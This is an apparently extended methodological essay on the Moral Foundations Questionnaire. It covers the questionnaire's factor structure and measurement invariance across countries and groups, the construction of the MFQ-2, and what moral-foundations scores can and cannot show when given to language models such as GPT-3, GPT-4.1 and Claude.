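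Careless respondents are an unlikely explanation, because another questionnaire in the same survey, on general beliefs about how the world works, caused estimation problems in only two countries. But the study has weaknesses that could have worsened the MFQ's results in particular. Every respondent saw the items in the same order, which may have inflated correlations between adjacent items, and the short form has too few items per foundation to support separate format factors.

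Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Besides leaving out the judgment items, they grouped their 30 societies into a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD bloc instead of fitting each country separately. Pooling into large samples makes estimates steadier but hides any differences between countries within a bloc. Atari and colleagues object to the split for a similar reason, which is that societies are Western to varying degrees.

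The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz found the same five factors in both blocs and called the model stable, although the loadings differed. The Oregon researchers asked whether countries could justifiably be compared, which is a harder test. Unequal loadings rule out scalar invariance, so neither study supports ranking countries by their scores.

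Groups within one country can differ too. PsyPost reported that a study led by Don Davis and Kenneth Rice of Georgia State University found that the theory does not replicate well among Black Americans. In two samples, the second with 490 people, the loadings were equal for Black and White respondents but the intercepts were not. Because the loadings were equal, the researchers could compare how strongly the foundations correlated with conservatism in each group, and they found weaker correlations for authority and purity among Black respondents. Because the intercepts differed, the two groups' average scores are not comparable. Later work by some of the same psychologists found that the purity items also work differently for religious and non-religious people, much as in the example of countries A and B.

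The Iranian results are the most damaging. Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020), in *Foundations of morality in Iran*, ran six studies with 1,945 participants and found that even the basic five-factor pattern did not hold across Iran and the United States. This was partly because the item about acts being wrong because they are unnatural was hard to translate into Persian. But the foundations also related to each other differently. Among Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another, with no links between the clusters, while in Iran all five were densely connected. In interviews, Iranians also described a set of values called qeirat, roughly a protective sense of honour, which the five foundations do not cover.

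Translators can create such differences without anyone noticing. Some items in the Polish MFQ do not match the English ones, but researchers have still compared Polish scores with those of other countries.

### Building the MFQ-2

Several of the original theorists responded by writing a new questionnaire. Atari and colleagues accepted the criticism that the theory had neglected inequality, and they split fairness into equality, the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. A person can want hard workers to earn more and still want a more equal society, so one scale could not represent both views. The new scores support the split, since equality and proportionality correlated at only .21 on average across 19 countries, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates.

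Atari and colleagues wrote 116 items and cut them down over four rounds of testing. They gave the items to 840 people in the United States and India and kept 90. The second round added Iran and left 71. The third cut the list to 50 using 1,549 people in the United States, Ecuador and China, countries chosen because they are culturally far apart. In the last round, 3,902 people in 19 further countries answered the 50 items, about 205 in each country, with quotas for age, gender and political orientation. The researchers kept six items per foundation. They dropped items that loaded weakly, repeated others, or loaded on more than one factor.

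All 36 items are statements that respondents rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Dropping the relevance items removes the mixture of formats that Wormley and colleagues had shown to be a major source of misfit in the MFQ-30.

Reliability is also much better. Atari and colleagues report omega, a relative of alpha that allows for unequal item loadings. Its average across the 19 countries ranges from .82 for purity to .90 for care, and the lowest value is .73, for purity in Japan. Part of the gain comes from repetitive items. Three of the six equality items are slightly different wordings of the idea that society would be better if everyone had about the same income, and people who agree with one will naturally agree with the others.

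### Why the fit is so good

Atari and colleagues fitted the six-factor model to the 19-country data using exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) and got a CFI of .979 and an RMSEA of .024, far better than any reported for the MFQ-30. ESEM combines exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst fixes the number of factors and gets the usual fit indices, but every item can load on every factor.

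An ordinary confirmatory model with 36 items and six correlated factors has 579 degrees of freedom. ESEM adds 180 loadings, one for each item on each of the five factors it does not belong to. Thirty of these only fix the rotation, so ESEM has 429 degrees of freedom, and the data can contradict the model in 150 fewer ways.

There is a decent argument for allowing cross-loadings, as ESEM does. Hardly any item measures a single thing, and a confirmatory model that sets every small cross-loading to zero usually accounts for the resulting correlations by making the factors look more alike than they are. But an item that measures authority as much as purity worsens the fit of a confirmatory model and not that of ESEM. Atari and colleagues also fitted a multigroup confirmatory model in the 19 countries, with a CFI of .896 and an RMSEA of .052. They call this strong evidence that the same structure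 holds everywhere, though the CFI falls just short of even the lenient standard of .90. They had also used the same 3,902 respondents to choose the final items, which makes both figures look better than they should.

With ESEM, then, the loadings matter more than the fit. These are the loadings for loyalty and purity, with the items shortened:

| Item | Loading on own factor | Highest loading elsewhere |
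|---|---|---|
| **Loyalty** | | |
| Upset by disloyalty to one's country | .83 | .04 (care) |
| Teach children loyalty to their country | .78 | .12 (authority) |
| Defend the country if called upon | .70 | .08 (purity) |
| Love one's own community | .37 | .21 (authority) |
| Pride when a community member wins abroad | .27 | .28 (authority) |
| Loyal members make a sports team strong | .10 | .36 (authority) |
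| **Purity** | | |
| Chastity is a virtue | .84 | .05 (care) |
| Admire virginity until marriage | .79 | .09 (authority) |
| Uneasy about a harmless fetish | .48 | .12 (loyalty) |
| Upset by foul language | .29 | .28 (loyalty) |
| Prefer natural medicines | .25 | .23 (equality) |
| Treat the body as a temple | .21 | .37 (authority) |

The loyalty factor is mostly about one's country, and the purity factor is mostly about sexual restraint. In a purity score, the item on natural medicines nevertheless counts as much as the one on chastity. Equal weighting is not a problem for care, because all six of its items load between .64 and .74 on their own factor.

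### Whether countries can be compared on the MFQ-2

Exact scalar invariance across 19 countries is almost impossible to achieve, since every loading and intercept would have to match in all of them. Atari and colleagues used a less strict method called alignment. It starts with a model in which each country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then sets each country's factor averages and variances so that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across countries and only a few differ substantially. The method's inventors suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the averages are comparable if at most 25 percent of the loadings and intercepts still differ.

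| Foundation | Intercepts that differ |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

The loadings hardly differed across countries. Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare countries on every foundation except purity, where they advise caution. The most problematic purity item was the one on treating the body as a temple. Their conclusion about the other foundations is a claim of approximate invariance, and loyalty barely qualified. Of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries), 28, or 24.6 percent, were non-invariant, and one more would have put it over the limit.

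This is still a real improvement on the MFQ-30, whose structure had broken down before anyone could get as far as counting intercepts.

### Independent tests

Zakharin and Bates tested the revision in Britain and the United States in 2023. They confirmed the six factors, except that loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to clan, as it had in their work on the MFQ-30. The item loadings above also suggest this split.

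Frisari, Bonora and colleagues (2025), in *Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2*, confirmed the six factors in 947 Italian adults with an ordinary confirmatory analysis. They report only configural invariance between men and women, so a gap between the average scores of Italian men and women could come from the items. Across age groups they report metric invariance, which is slightly stronger, as they had at a conference (Frisari, Bonora and colleagues, 2024). They recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know.

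*The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports four preregistered studies in Spain, the largest with 956 people. The researchers found the translated scales reliable and recommend them for use there.

The Ghanaian results are more mixed. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalyses the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers, who took the questionnaire in English. A plain confirmatory model with six factors fitted very well (CFI .980, RMSEA .043), and it passed even the strictest test of invariance between men and women, which also requires equal residual variances. But alpha for purity was only .58. The individualizing and binding factors also correlated at .97, so for practical purposes they were one broad moral factor in this sample.

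The same paper describes a disagreement about how much invariance researchers should require. Some methodologists insist on scalar invariance for comparing factor averages, and on equal residual variances as well for comparing raw scores. Others reply that these requirements discard useful findings and that configural or metric invariance is enough for many psychological questions. The lenient position is strong when researchers are testing whether purity correlates with religiosity in two countries. It is much weaker when they want to say which country scores higher, because in the example of A and B the ranking was wrong even though only two intercepts differed.

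### A rival set of factors

A team in Turkey gave the MFQ-2 to 1,099 people, matched to the population in age and gender, and compared it with a questionnaire based on a different theory, morality as cooperation, which Curry and colleagues promote. According to this theory, moral rules are solutions to problems of living and working together. It has seven kinds of moral concern: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. The theory includes care within other concerns, such as family, and excludes purity because it does not directly help people cooperate.

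Both theories fitted the data under ESEM, so fit alone gave little reason to prefer either list of moral concerns. The CFI was .990 for the six factors of the MFQ-2 and .997 for the seven cooperation factors. For the MFQ-2, the ordinary confirmatory model fitted clearly worse, with an RMSEA of .073 compared with .030 under ESEM. Five MFQ-2 items, three of them meant to measure authority, loaded more strongly on another foundation than on their own.

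The Turkish researchers therefore also tested what the scores predict. Participants played two games in which they could win real money, and a lottery decided whose choices counted. In one, players could keep their money or put some into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Contributions correlated at .22 with the total cooperation score and at .06 with the total MFQ-2 score. In the other game, players decided how much to give to a passive partner. The amount given correlated at .15 with the cooperation score, and care was the only one of the six foundations related to it, at .07. But averaged over all eight outcomes, which included religiosity, political ideology and reasoning tests, the MFQ-2 accounted for 12 percent of the variance and the cooperation measure for 5 percent.

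None of these correlations is large, and the comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers used only the relevance items of the cooperation questionnaire, because its judgment items had performed badly in earlier work, while the MFQ-2 has only statements. Still, a theory with no foundation for care or purity predicted generosity better, which gives some reason to doubt that the six foundations are the basic parts of human morality.

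### One moral factor, or a habit of high answers

In Turkey, as in Ghana, the individualizing and binding factors were nearly impossible to tell apart. Their estimated correlation ranged from .87 to 1.30 depending on the model, although a true correlation can't exceed 1. The Turkish researchers settled on a single overall factor above the six foundations. Their cluster analysis separated 533 people who scored high on all six foundations from 566 who scored low on all six. Zakharin and Bates, by contrast, needed both broad factors to fit their British and American data, so the division into individualizing and binding may be a Western pattern.

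Like the general factor in the MFQ-30, this overall factor could reflect either real moral concern or response bias. The revised questionnaire does not help separate the two, because none of its 36 items is reverse-keyed. Atari and colleagues did replace the agree-disagree scale, which survey researchers had warned them about, and this may reduce respondents' tendency to agree. They also removed people who failed attention checks. Neither step identifies attentive respondents who tend to pick the upper end of any scale, and such respondents would be grouped into the Turkish cluster that scored high on everything.

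## Which claims about a model depend on the human factor structure

Suppose a language model answers the six purity items of the MFQ-30 with 3 for decency, 3 and 1 for the two items on disgusting acts, 1 for unnatural acts, and 0 for both God's approval and chastity. Its purity score is the mean of these answers, 8/6 or about 1.3, compared with 2.1 for politically moderate Americans. A researcher who reports this score could be making several different claims, only some of which depend on how many factors the questionnaire measures in people.

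In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane recommends listing the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to a claim, then judging how plausible they are. The table applies this method to five claims about the purity score, starting with the most modest.

| Claim | What has to be true | Needs the human factor model? | Needs invariance between people and models? |
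|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gave these answers to these items. | The record of prompts, settings and answers is accurate. | No | No |
| 2. It rates the purity items lower than the care items. | Both groups of items use the same scales. | No | No |
| 3. It has little concern for purity, which causes the low ratings. | The trait exists in the model and affects its answers. | Only if "purity" means the human trait | Only if "purity" means the human trait |
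| 4. It resembles human liberals. | Equal scores mean equal concern in people and models. | Yes | Yes, including equal intercepts |
| 5. The score predicts how it will act where its values matter for safety. | Scores and behaviour go together in models. | Only if the prediction comes from research on people | Only if the prediction comes from research on people |

### What the claims require

Even recording a model's answers takes some care, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of this kind, put every question to the model 50 times and scored the most common answer. Its results therefore support claims about a model's usual answers to one form of prompt.

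The comparison between purity and care items is also simple arithmetic, and it is fair with respect to format, since both groups mix the two formats equally. But a lower average on purity doesn't show that the language model cares less about purity than about care. Some items are easier to endorse than others, and moderate Americans also score much lower on purity than on care. In the factor model, the intercepts absorb such differences, and each factor has its own arbitrary zero, usually the average of a reference group. The factor model therefore can't show that someone's position on care is higher than their position on purity, except relative to other respondents. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), which gave the MFQ-2 to four language models in eight languages, nevertheless treats a higher average as a sign that the language model attaches more importance to those values.

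"It resembles liberals" has a harmless version and an ambitious one. The harmless version is that the model's five averages are closer to those of American liberals than to those of conservatives, which anyone can check with a calculator. The ambitious version is that the model shares the liberals' moral concerns, and this requires invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a strict definition:

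F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the respondent's position on the factor, and g is the group. If a person and a model have the same concern for purity, knowing which of them is answering should not help predict the answers.

This could fail on the same two items as in the example of countries A and B. Suppose the developer trained the model to avoid religious matters, and this alone lowered its answers on God's approval and chastity by two points each. Without that training, its purity score would have been 12/6 = 2.0, almost the same as that of moderate Americans, so nearly the whole gap would come from the model avoiding religious matters.

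Sühr and colleagues also object that comparing a model's scores with human averages is too easy a test. Any set of five scores will be closest to some human group's averages, and a researcher can always attribute odd scores to an unusual personality. A resemblance to a human group is better evidence if it leads to a further prediction that could turn out false.

The claim that scores predict behaviour is the most ambitious in practical terms, but it doesn't require a factor model. Harper and Rhodes predicted votes on leaving the European Union about equally well with either grouping of the items. With scores and records of behaviour for many models, researchers could test in the same way whether the purity score predicts, say, how much weight a hospital chatbot gives to a family's religious wishes about a dead relative's body. They can't assume that predictions from studies of people will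 hold for models, because the score may measure something else in a model. The direct evidence so far is discouraging. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it acts on them. According to Sühr and colleagues, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match behaviour on related tasks.

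### A score as an effect or as a summary

Whether the purity score is evidence of a trait depends on the direction of causation between the score and the answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden contrast two kinds of model in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. In a reflective model, the trait causes the answers. For example, dominant people tend to agree that they would make a good military leader because they are dominant. This is the ordinary factor model, x = τ + Λξ + ε.

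In a formative model, the measurements come first and the variable summarises them:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ₆x₆ + ζ

The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers build from income, education and neighbourhood. Getting a raise improves a person's status, not the other way around. The γs are weights and ζ is a remainder. In a purity score read this way, each weight is 1/6 and there is no remainder.

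The dispute over factors does not affect the formative reading. Income and neighbourhood would both count towards status even if they were unrelated, and six purity items can likewise be averaged without correlating, so a poor CFI is no objection. Researchers have to defend their choice of items instead. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) lists a content check as mandatory for formative scores but only as useful for reflective ones. The purity items could do badly on such a check because they include two about disgusting acts but none about food or corpses, although Haidt and Joseph's original argument for purity drew on religious rules about both.

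The weights are open to the same kind of criticism. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models that has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. In a simple average over all questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, and nobody has argued that it is six times as good a sign of intelligence. Similarly, disgust makes up a third of the purity score because it has two of the six items. Researchers who want to predict an outcome can choose the weights that predict it best, as they might weight income and education to predict health.

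On the formative reading, a purity score can't explain a model's ratings, because an average can't cause the ratings that go into it. "The model gave chastity a 0 because its purity is low" would mean only that it gave a 0 because an average including that 0 is low. The score also can't be wrong about the model, except through bad arithmetic, because this reading assumes no true level of concern behind the ratings. Because the items define the quantity, purity scores from the MFQ-30 and the MFQ-2 would be different quantities with the same name, and neither could confirm the other. A researcher who calls the score a summary when critics bring up factor analysis, and then explains the model's behaviour by its low concern for purity, is using both readings at once.

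### What it would take for a model to have the trait

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) applies this definition to language models. It argues that inferring a trait from a model's questionnaire score presupposes that the trait exists in models, that the questionnaire measures it, and that it does so in the same way as in people. A model will nearly always produce some answer, so researchers can nearly always compute an average score, whether or not the trait exists.

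They gave personality questionnaires to GPT models and found no sensible factors in the answers. They do not regard factor analysis as proof either way, because a common factor shows only that some shared cause is plausible, without identifying it. They also require that a test work the same way in people and models. This is necessary for calling a model's trait by its human name or comparing its level with people's, but it is too strong for some other purposes, because a model could have a trait that the items measure in a way peculiar to models.

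Using factors to explain answers is a problem for people as well as models. Psychologists find factors by looking at differences between people, and *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that such factors do not explain how any one person arrives at an answer. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which each individual had a different factor structure, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the group's data very well. Even if a purity factor fitted Americans' answers perfectly, it would not show that a concern for purity produces any particular American's answers.

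With language models, researchers have to decide what to treat as the group. They can test many models once each to learn how models differ, or they can test one model many times, as Peereboom and colleagues did, treating each model as a population from which to draw samples. The second approach can miss a trait that a model has, even though it seems closer to a claim about one model. If a model had a completely fixed, low concern for purity, its answers would vary between runs only by chance, and that variation need not be correlated across questions, so the analysis would find no factor. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population, in which case this kind of analysis cannot estimate its factors properly.

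Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many are variants of a few base models, so testing them all would give far fewer than 4,500 independent respondents. Researchers have not yet agreed on what a representative sample of models would be.

### If the factors are unstable in people

The model's answers, and the gap between its purity and care ratings, are the same however many factors there are in people. Psychologists' disagreement about the human factors therefore doesn't imply that the scores are meaningless in models.

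A factor structure can also be stable in models when it is unstable in people. If developers trained their models, to varying degrees, to treat private conduct as nobody else's business, the heavily trained models would rate all six purity items low and the lightly trained ones would rate them higher. A factor analysis across these models could find a single purity factor, even though human answers seem to separate religion from disgust. The factor would be real, but it would measure a training policy. Sühr and colleagues propose looking for such dimensions directly, since some human traits may be meaningless for models and some useful descriptions of models may have no human counterpart.

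This is so far only a possibility, and anyone who relies on it has to show that the factor exists. A better argument for the sceptic is that, if "purity" covers two or more separate concerns in people, there is no single human trait for a model's purity score to measure. That undermines the claim that the model lacks the human concern for purity, and with it the ambitious version of the claim that the model resembles liberals.

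### If the questionnaire is validated

The opposite shortcut is to rely on the questionnaire's reputation. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives models the MFQ-2, which it calls "a well-established psychometric instrument", but lists fairness and liberty among its foundations instead of equality and proportionality. Even if the list were correct, the questionnaire's reputation would still come from studies of people rather than models.

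The American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies publish the main American guidelines for testing, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under these guidelines, validity depends on how people interpret scores for a particular use, and anyone who adopts a new interpretation should justify it. *The Concept of Validity* instead treats validity as a property of the test, but that view also requires the attribute to exist in whoever takes the test. Psychologists who translated the MFQ-2 into Italian and Spanish tested it again on Italians and Spaniards, who differ from Americans far less than a language model does.

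*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains why it matters that the respondent is a model rather than a person. A model might endorse the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have either. Similarly, a model's rating of 3 on a disgust item might come from some analogue of disgust or only from what people have written about it. These doubts don't prove that models lack such traits, and Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that models lack personality traits. But researchers can test whether the factor model explains the answers of models as well as those of people.

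### The case for questionnaires as descriptions

These questionnaires are best defended without any claim about traits. The MFQ-30 has fixed wording, a public scoring key and a large body of human answers. It covers subjects such as God, the nation and gender roles that an improvised list might leave out. Many researchers already know its vocabulary. Of the 69 papers on models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, nine used moral foundations theory, more than used any other framework. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) defends moral profiles on roughly these grounds, as context for deploying and comparing models. If a new version of a model rates the purity items a point higher than the old one, its developer knows that something changed and can look for the cause, whatever those items turn out to measure.

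Comparisons between models may also be more reliable than comparisons with people. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options and scored how often each model chose a given side. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same when they changed the role, the topic, the language or the amount of randomness in the answers, although the scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. A shift of 20 percent would be one point on the MFQ-30. If a different prompt raised two models from 1.3 and 2.0 to 2.3 and 3.0, their order would be unchanged, but both would move from below the moderate Americans' 2.1 to above it.

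*GYROval* uses its own scenarios, so someone would have to repeat the test with the MFQ-30. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings can be useful even when the scores do not measure a trait, but they warn, from experience with other benchmarks, that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises against giving models the standard items word for word, because a model may reproduce answers from its training data. Paraphrasing the items reduces that risk but loses some of the comparability that made the questionnaire attractive.

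The same paper suggests naming scores after the observed behaviour and using the human name only where researchers have shown that the measurement is equivalent. The 1.3 would then be called the model's average rating of six items about decency, disgust, unnatural acts, God and chastity. Printing the six ratings beside it would show that the first four average 2.0 and that the zeros for God's approval and chastity lower the score.

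## Moral and political profiles assigned to language models

Researchers who give a moral questionnaire to a language model often compare it to a kind of person, usually a liberal or a conservative. The human evidence for this comparison comes from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, whose four studies all found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. An even profile is therefore part of what identifies a conservative. This makes it hard to interpret an even profile from a language model, because a profile can also be even when there is no moral pattern behind it.

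### The political pattern in people

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, published separate averages for relevance and judgment items from a sample of 2,212 American visitors to a research website. Averaging the two formats gives these scores on the 0 to 5 scale:

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.08 |
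| Loyalty | 2.23 | 2.52 |
| Authority | 2.42 | 3.23 |
| Purity | 1.98 | 3.03 |

The liberals' highest and lowest scores are 1.8 points apart, the conservatives' only 0.7.

These are averages of groups that overlap a good deal. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the published standard deviations imply about a 68 percent chance that a randomly chosen liberal rates the care considerations as more relevant than a randomly chosen conservative does, and about an 83 percent chance that the conservative scores higher on the purity statements. One person's profile is therefore weak evidence of their politics. The link also varies between populations. Davis and Rice's group found it weaker for authority and purity among Black Americans.

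It is also unclear whether moral concerns shape politics or the reverse. Moral foundations theorists usually treat the foundations as the source of political differences. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith took the opposite view in their 2019 article *Ideology justifies morality*. A South Korean study, *정치성향에 따른 도덕판단기준의 차이* (roughly, "differences in standards of moral judgment by political orientation"), found the usual political differences in moral concerns, then primed participants with a political orientation to test the causal direction. The priming changed the moral concerns they reported. If political identity even partly shapes the scores, a low purity score could be a result of liberal politics rather than an explanation for them.

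### GPT-3 as a conservative

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one of Google's PaLM, all now several generations old. The researchers gave the model each MFQ-30 question separately, with the list of permitted answers and an irrelevant worked example, the sentence "The sky is blue" followed by a rating. They asked each question 50 times, varying the example's rating so that it would not bias the results. They scored the most common answer rather than the mean, because a mean can be a number that no human respondent could have chosen. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so the repeats differed mainly in the example's rating. That rating had only six possible values, so the 50 repeats gave little more information than six would have.

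They then compared each model *m* with each human group *g* by adding up the absolute differences on the five foundations:

d(m, g) = Σ |m_f − g_f|

The groups were liberals, moderates and conservatives from three samples. The table shows the nearest group in each sample, with the distance in brackets.

| Model | Online visitors | American students | Korean students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | Conservative (3.23) | Conservative (2.60) | Conservative (3.30) |
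| GPT-3 Curie | Conservative (4.77) | Moderate (3.75) | Conservative (3.50) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Conservative (1.23) | Conservative (2.57) | Conservative (2.57) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Conservative (2.77) | Moderate (2.62) | Moderate (1.82) |
| PaLM | Moderate (2.75) | Moderate (1.53) | Conservative (0.90) |

Liberals were not the closest group to any model. DaVinci2, which the researchers studied most closely, was at a distance of 1.23 from online conservatives and 4.03 from online liberals. The researchers suggested that the training data might lean slightly conservative, or might even contain completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

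But DaVinci2's distance from online moderates was only 1.48. That is 0.25 more than its distance from conservatives, an average of 0.05 points for each of the five foundations. Moving one answer by one point changes a foundation score by 0.17 and can change the difference between two distances by twice that, so one different answer could have placed DaVinci2 closest to moderates. The larger difference between its distances from conservatives and liberals needs another explanation.

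### A respondent with no moral pattern

Imagine a respondent who gives the same answer to all 30 items. Nobody would describe this person as having a political outlook, but the distance measure supplies one anyway. These are the distances from the liberal and conservative averages in the table of human scores above:

| Answer to every item | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|
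| 2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

The respondent who always answers 3 looks strongly conservative. For that respondent the calculation is

- from conservatives: .21 + .08 + .48 + .23 + .03 = 1.0
- from liberals: .77 + .77 + .78 + .59 + 1.02 = 3.9

These are close to DaVinci2's 1.23 and 4.03. Both sets of human averages come from visitors to the same website, though apparently not the same people. DaVinci2 scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority, so its profile was not completely flat, but the researchers themselves describe it as weighting the foundations more evenly than liberals do. A model with no moral pattern would have produced much the same headline result.

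A respondent with the same average score on every foundation is nearer to liberals if that score is below 2.33 and nearer to conservatives if it is above. On the judgment items, 2 means "slightly disagree" and 3 means "slightly agree", so a small general tendency to agree is enough to change the political label. A respondent who picks answers at random averages 2.5 on every foundation in the long run and is therefore nearer to conservatives.

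Subtracting each respondent's own average from their scores, and each group's from its scores, leaves only the shape of each profile. A flat profile still matches conservatives more closely, because their averages are flatter than liberals'. The flat profile becomes a row of zeros. The conservative averages become .19, .07, −.49, .22 and .02, a total of 1.0 from zero, and the liberal ones become .93, .94, −.61, −.42 and −.85, a total of 3.7. Subtraction makes the problem worse in one respect, because even a respondent who always answers 2 is now classified as conservative. Researchers could at least report the distances for a respondent who always answers 3 alongside the model's, so that readers can see how much of the resemblance a flat profile would produce.

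Very high answers cause another problem. If a model scores above both groups on every foundation, the absolute values drop out of the formula and

d(m, liberals) − d(m, conservatives) = (sum of conservative averages) − (sum of liberal averages)

The model's own scores no longer appear on the right side. Conservatives have the higher total, so every such model is closer to them by the same amount, whatever its profile.

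This seems to have happened in *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment* (Münker, 2024), which gave the MFQ-30 to seven open-weight models and used a version of the same distance measure. Llama 3 is 0.984 from the online liberals and 0.730 from the online conservatives, a difference of 0.254. Qwen is much further from both groups, at 1.621 and 1.367, but the difference is the same. The two models' differences also match in the American and Korean samples. The most likely explanation is that both models scored higher than every human group on every foundation. If so, their being closer to conservatives doesn't show which foundations they prioritize.

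Without a political prompt, all seven of Münker's models are closer to conservatives than to liberals in all three samples. Münker nevertheless writes that the models are closer to liberal groups and links this to reports that ChatGPT leans left. The published distances support this claim only for some of the models told to take a political identity.

### Later models and the liberal profile

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* reports MFQ-30 scores for 15 models from six families, including Claude 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. With no assigned character, the average model scored 4.11 on care, 4.41 on fairness, 2.53 on loyalty, 2.55 on authority and 1.95 on purity. This profile is at a distance of 1.5 from the 2012 liberal averages and 4.0 from the conservative ones, almost the reverse of DaVinci2's result. Twelve of the 15 models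 are closer to liberals. Both results come from the same questionnaire, so a change of instrument can't explain the reversal, but the prompts and scoring differed.

The exceptions are worth a look.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | From liberals | From conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
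| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o Mini gave every care item the top rating and scored much lower on the binding foundations, which is the liberal pattern. Its uncorrected scores are nearer to those of conservatives only because they are all high. Subtracting each profile's average puts the model at a distance of 1.1 from liberals and 3.6 from conservatives. GPT-4.1 Nano remains nearer to conservatives after the same correction because its profile is nearly flat.

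Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a more unusual profile, scoring lower on care than on purity. It is almost equally far from both groups. Its fairness score has a standard error of 1.00, the largest in the benchmark, although three of its other scores have standard errors of zero and it otherwise gives almost the same answers each time. This may mean that few of its answers were usable. GPT-4.1 shows that a model can differ from its nearest group. It is nearer to liberals, but its scores are more extreme than theirs on all five foundations, and its purity score is a full point lower.

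Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, also found a liberal slant using the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each of these short scenes describes a violation of one foundation. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority scene, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. The set also covers liberty and includes harmless breaches of social norms, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Kirgis asked 21 models from six providers to rate 116 scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), then subtracted the average rating a sample of Americans had given each scene.

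On average, the models rated care, fairness and liberty violations as more serious than the Americans did, and loyalty, authority and purity violations as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. For nearly every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but could not test this.

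Part of the slant could come from how models use the scale. Suppose people rate a mild scene at 1.5 and a serious one at 2.5. A model with the same priorities, but whose ratings fall 50% further from the midpoint of 2, would rate them at 1.25 and 2.75. If the loyalty scenes are mostly mild and the care scenes mostly serious, the model would appear to value care more and loyalty less than people do. The scenes about social norms offer slight evidence of this. Most of the models rated them at about zero, below the human average, and only the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did.

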